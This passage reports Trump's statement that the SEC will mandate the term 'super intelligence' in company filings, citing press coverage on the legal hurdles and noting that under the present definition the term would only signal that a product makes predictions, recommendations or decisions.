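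Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, will soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and could be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. Unless the definition also changes, a company that used the term in its filings would be telling investors only that its product makes predictions, recommendations or decisions.
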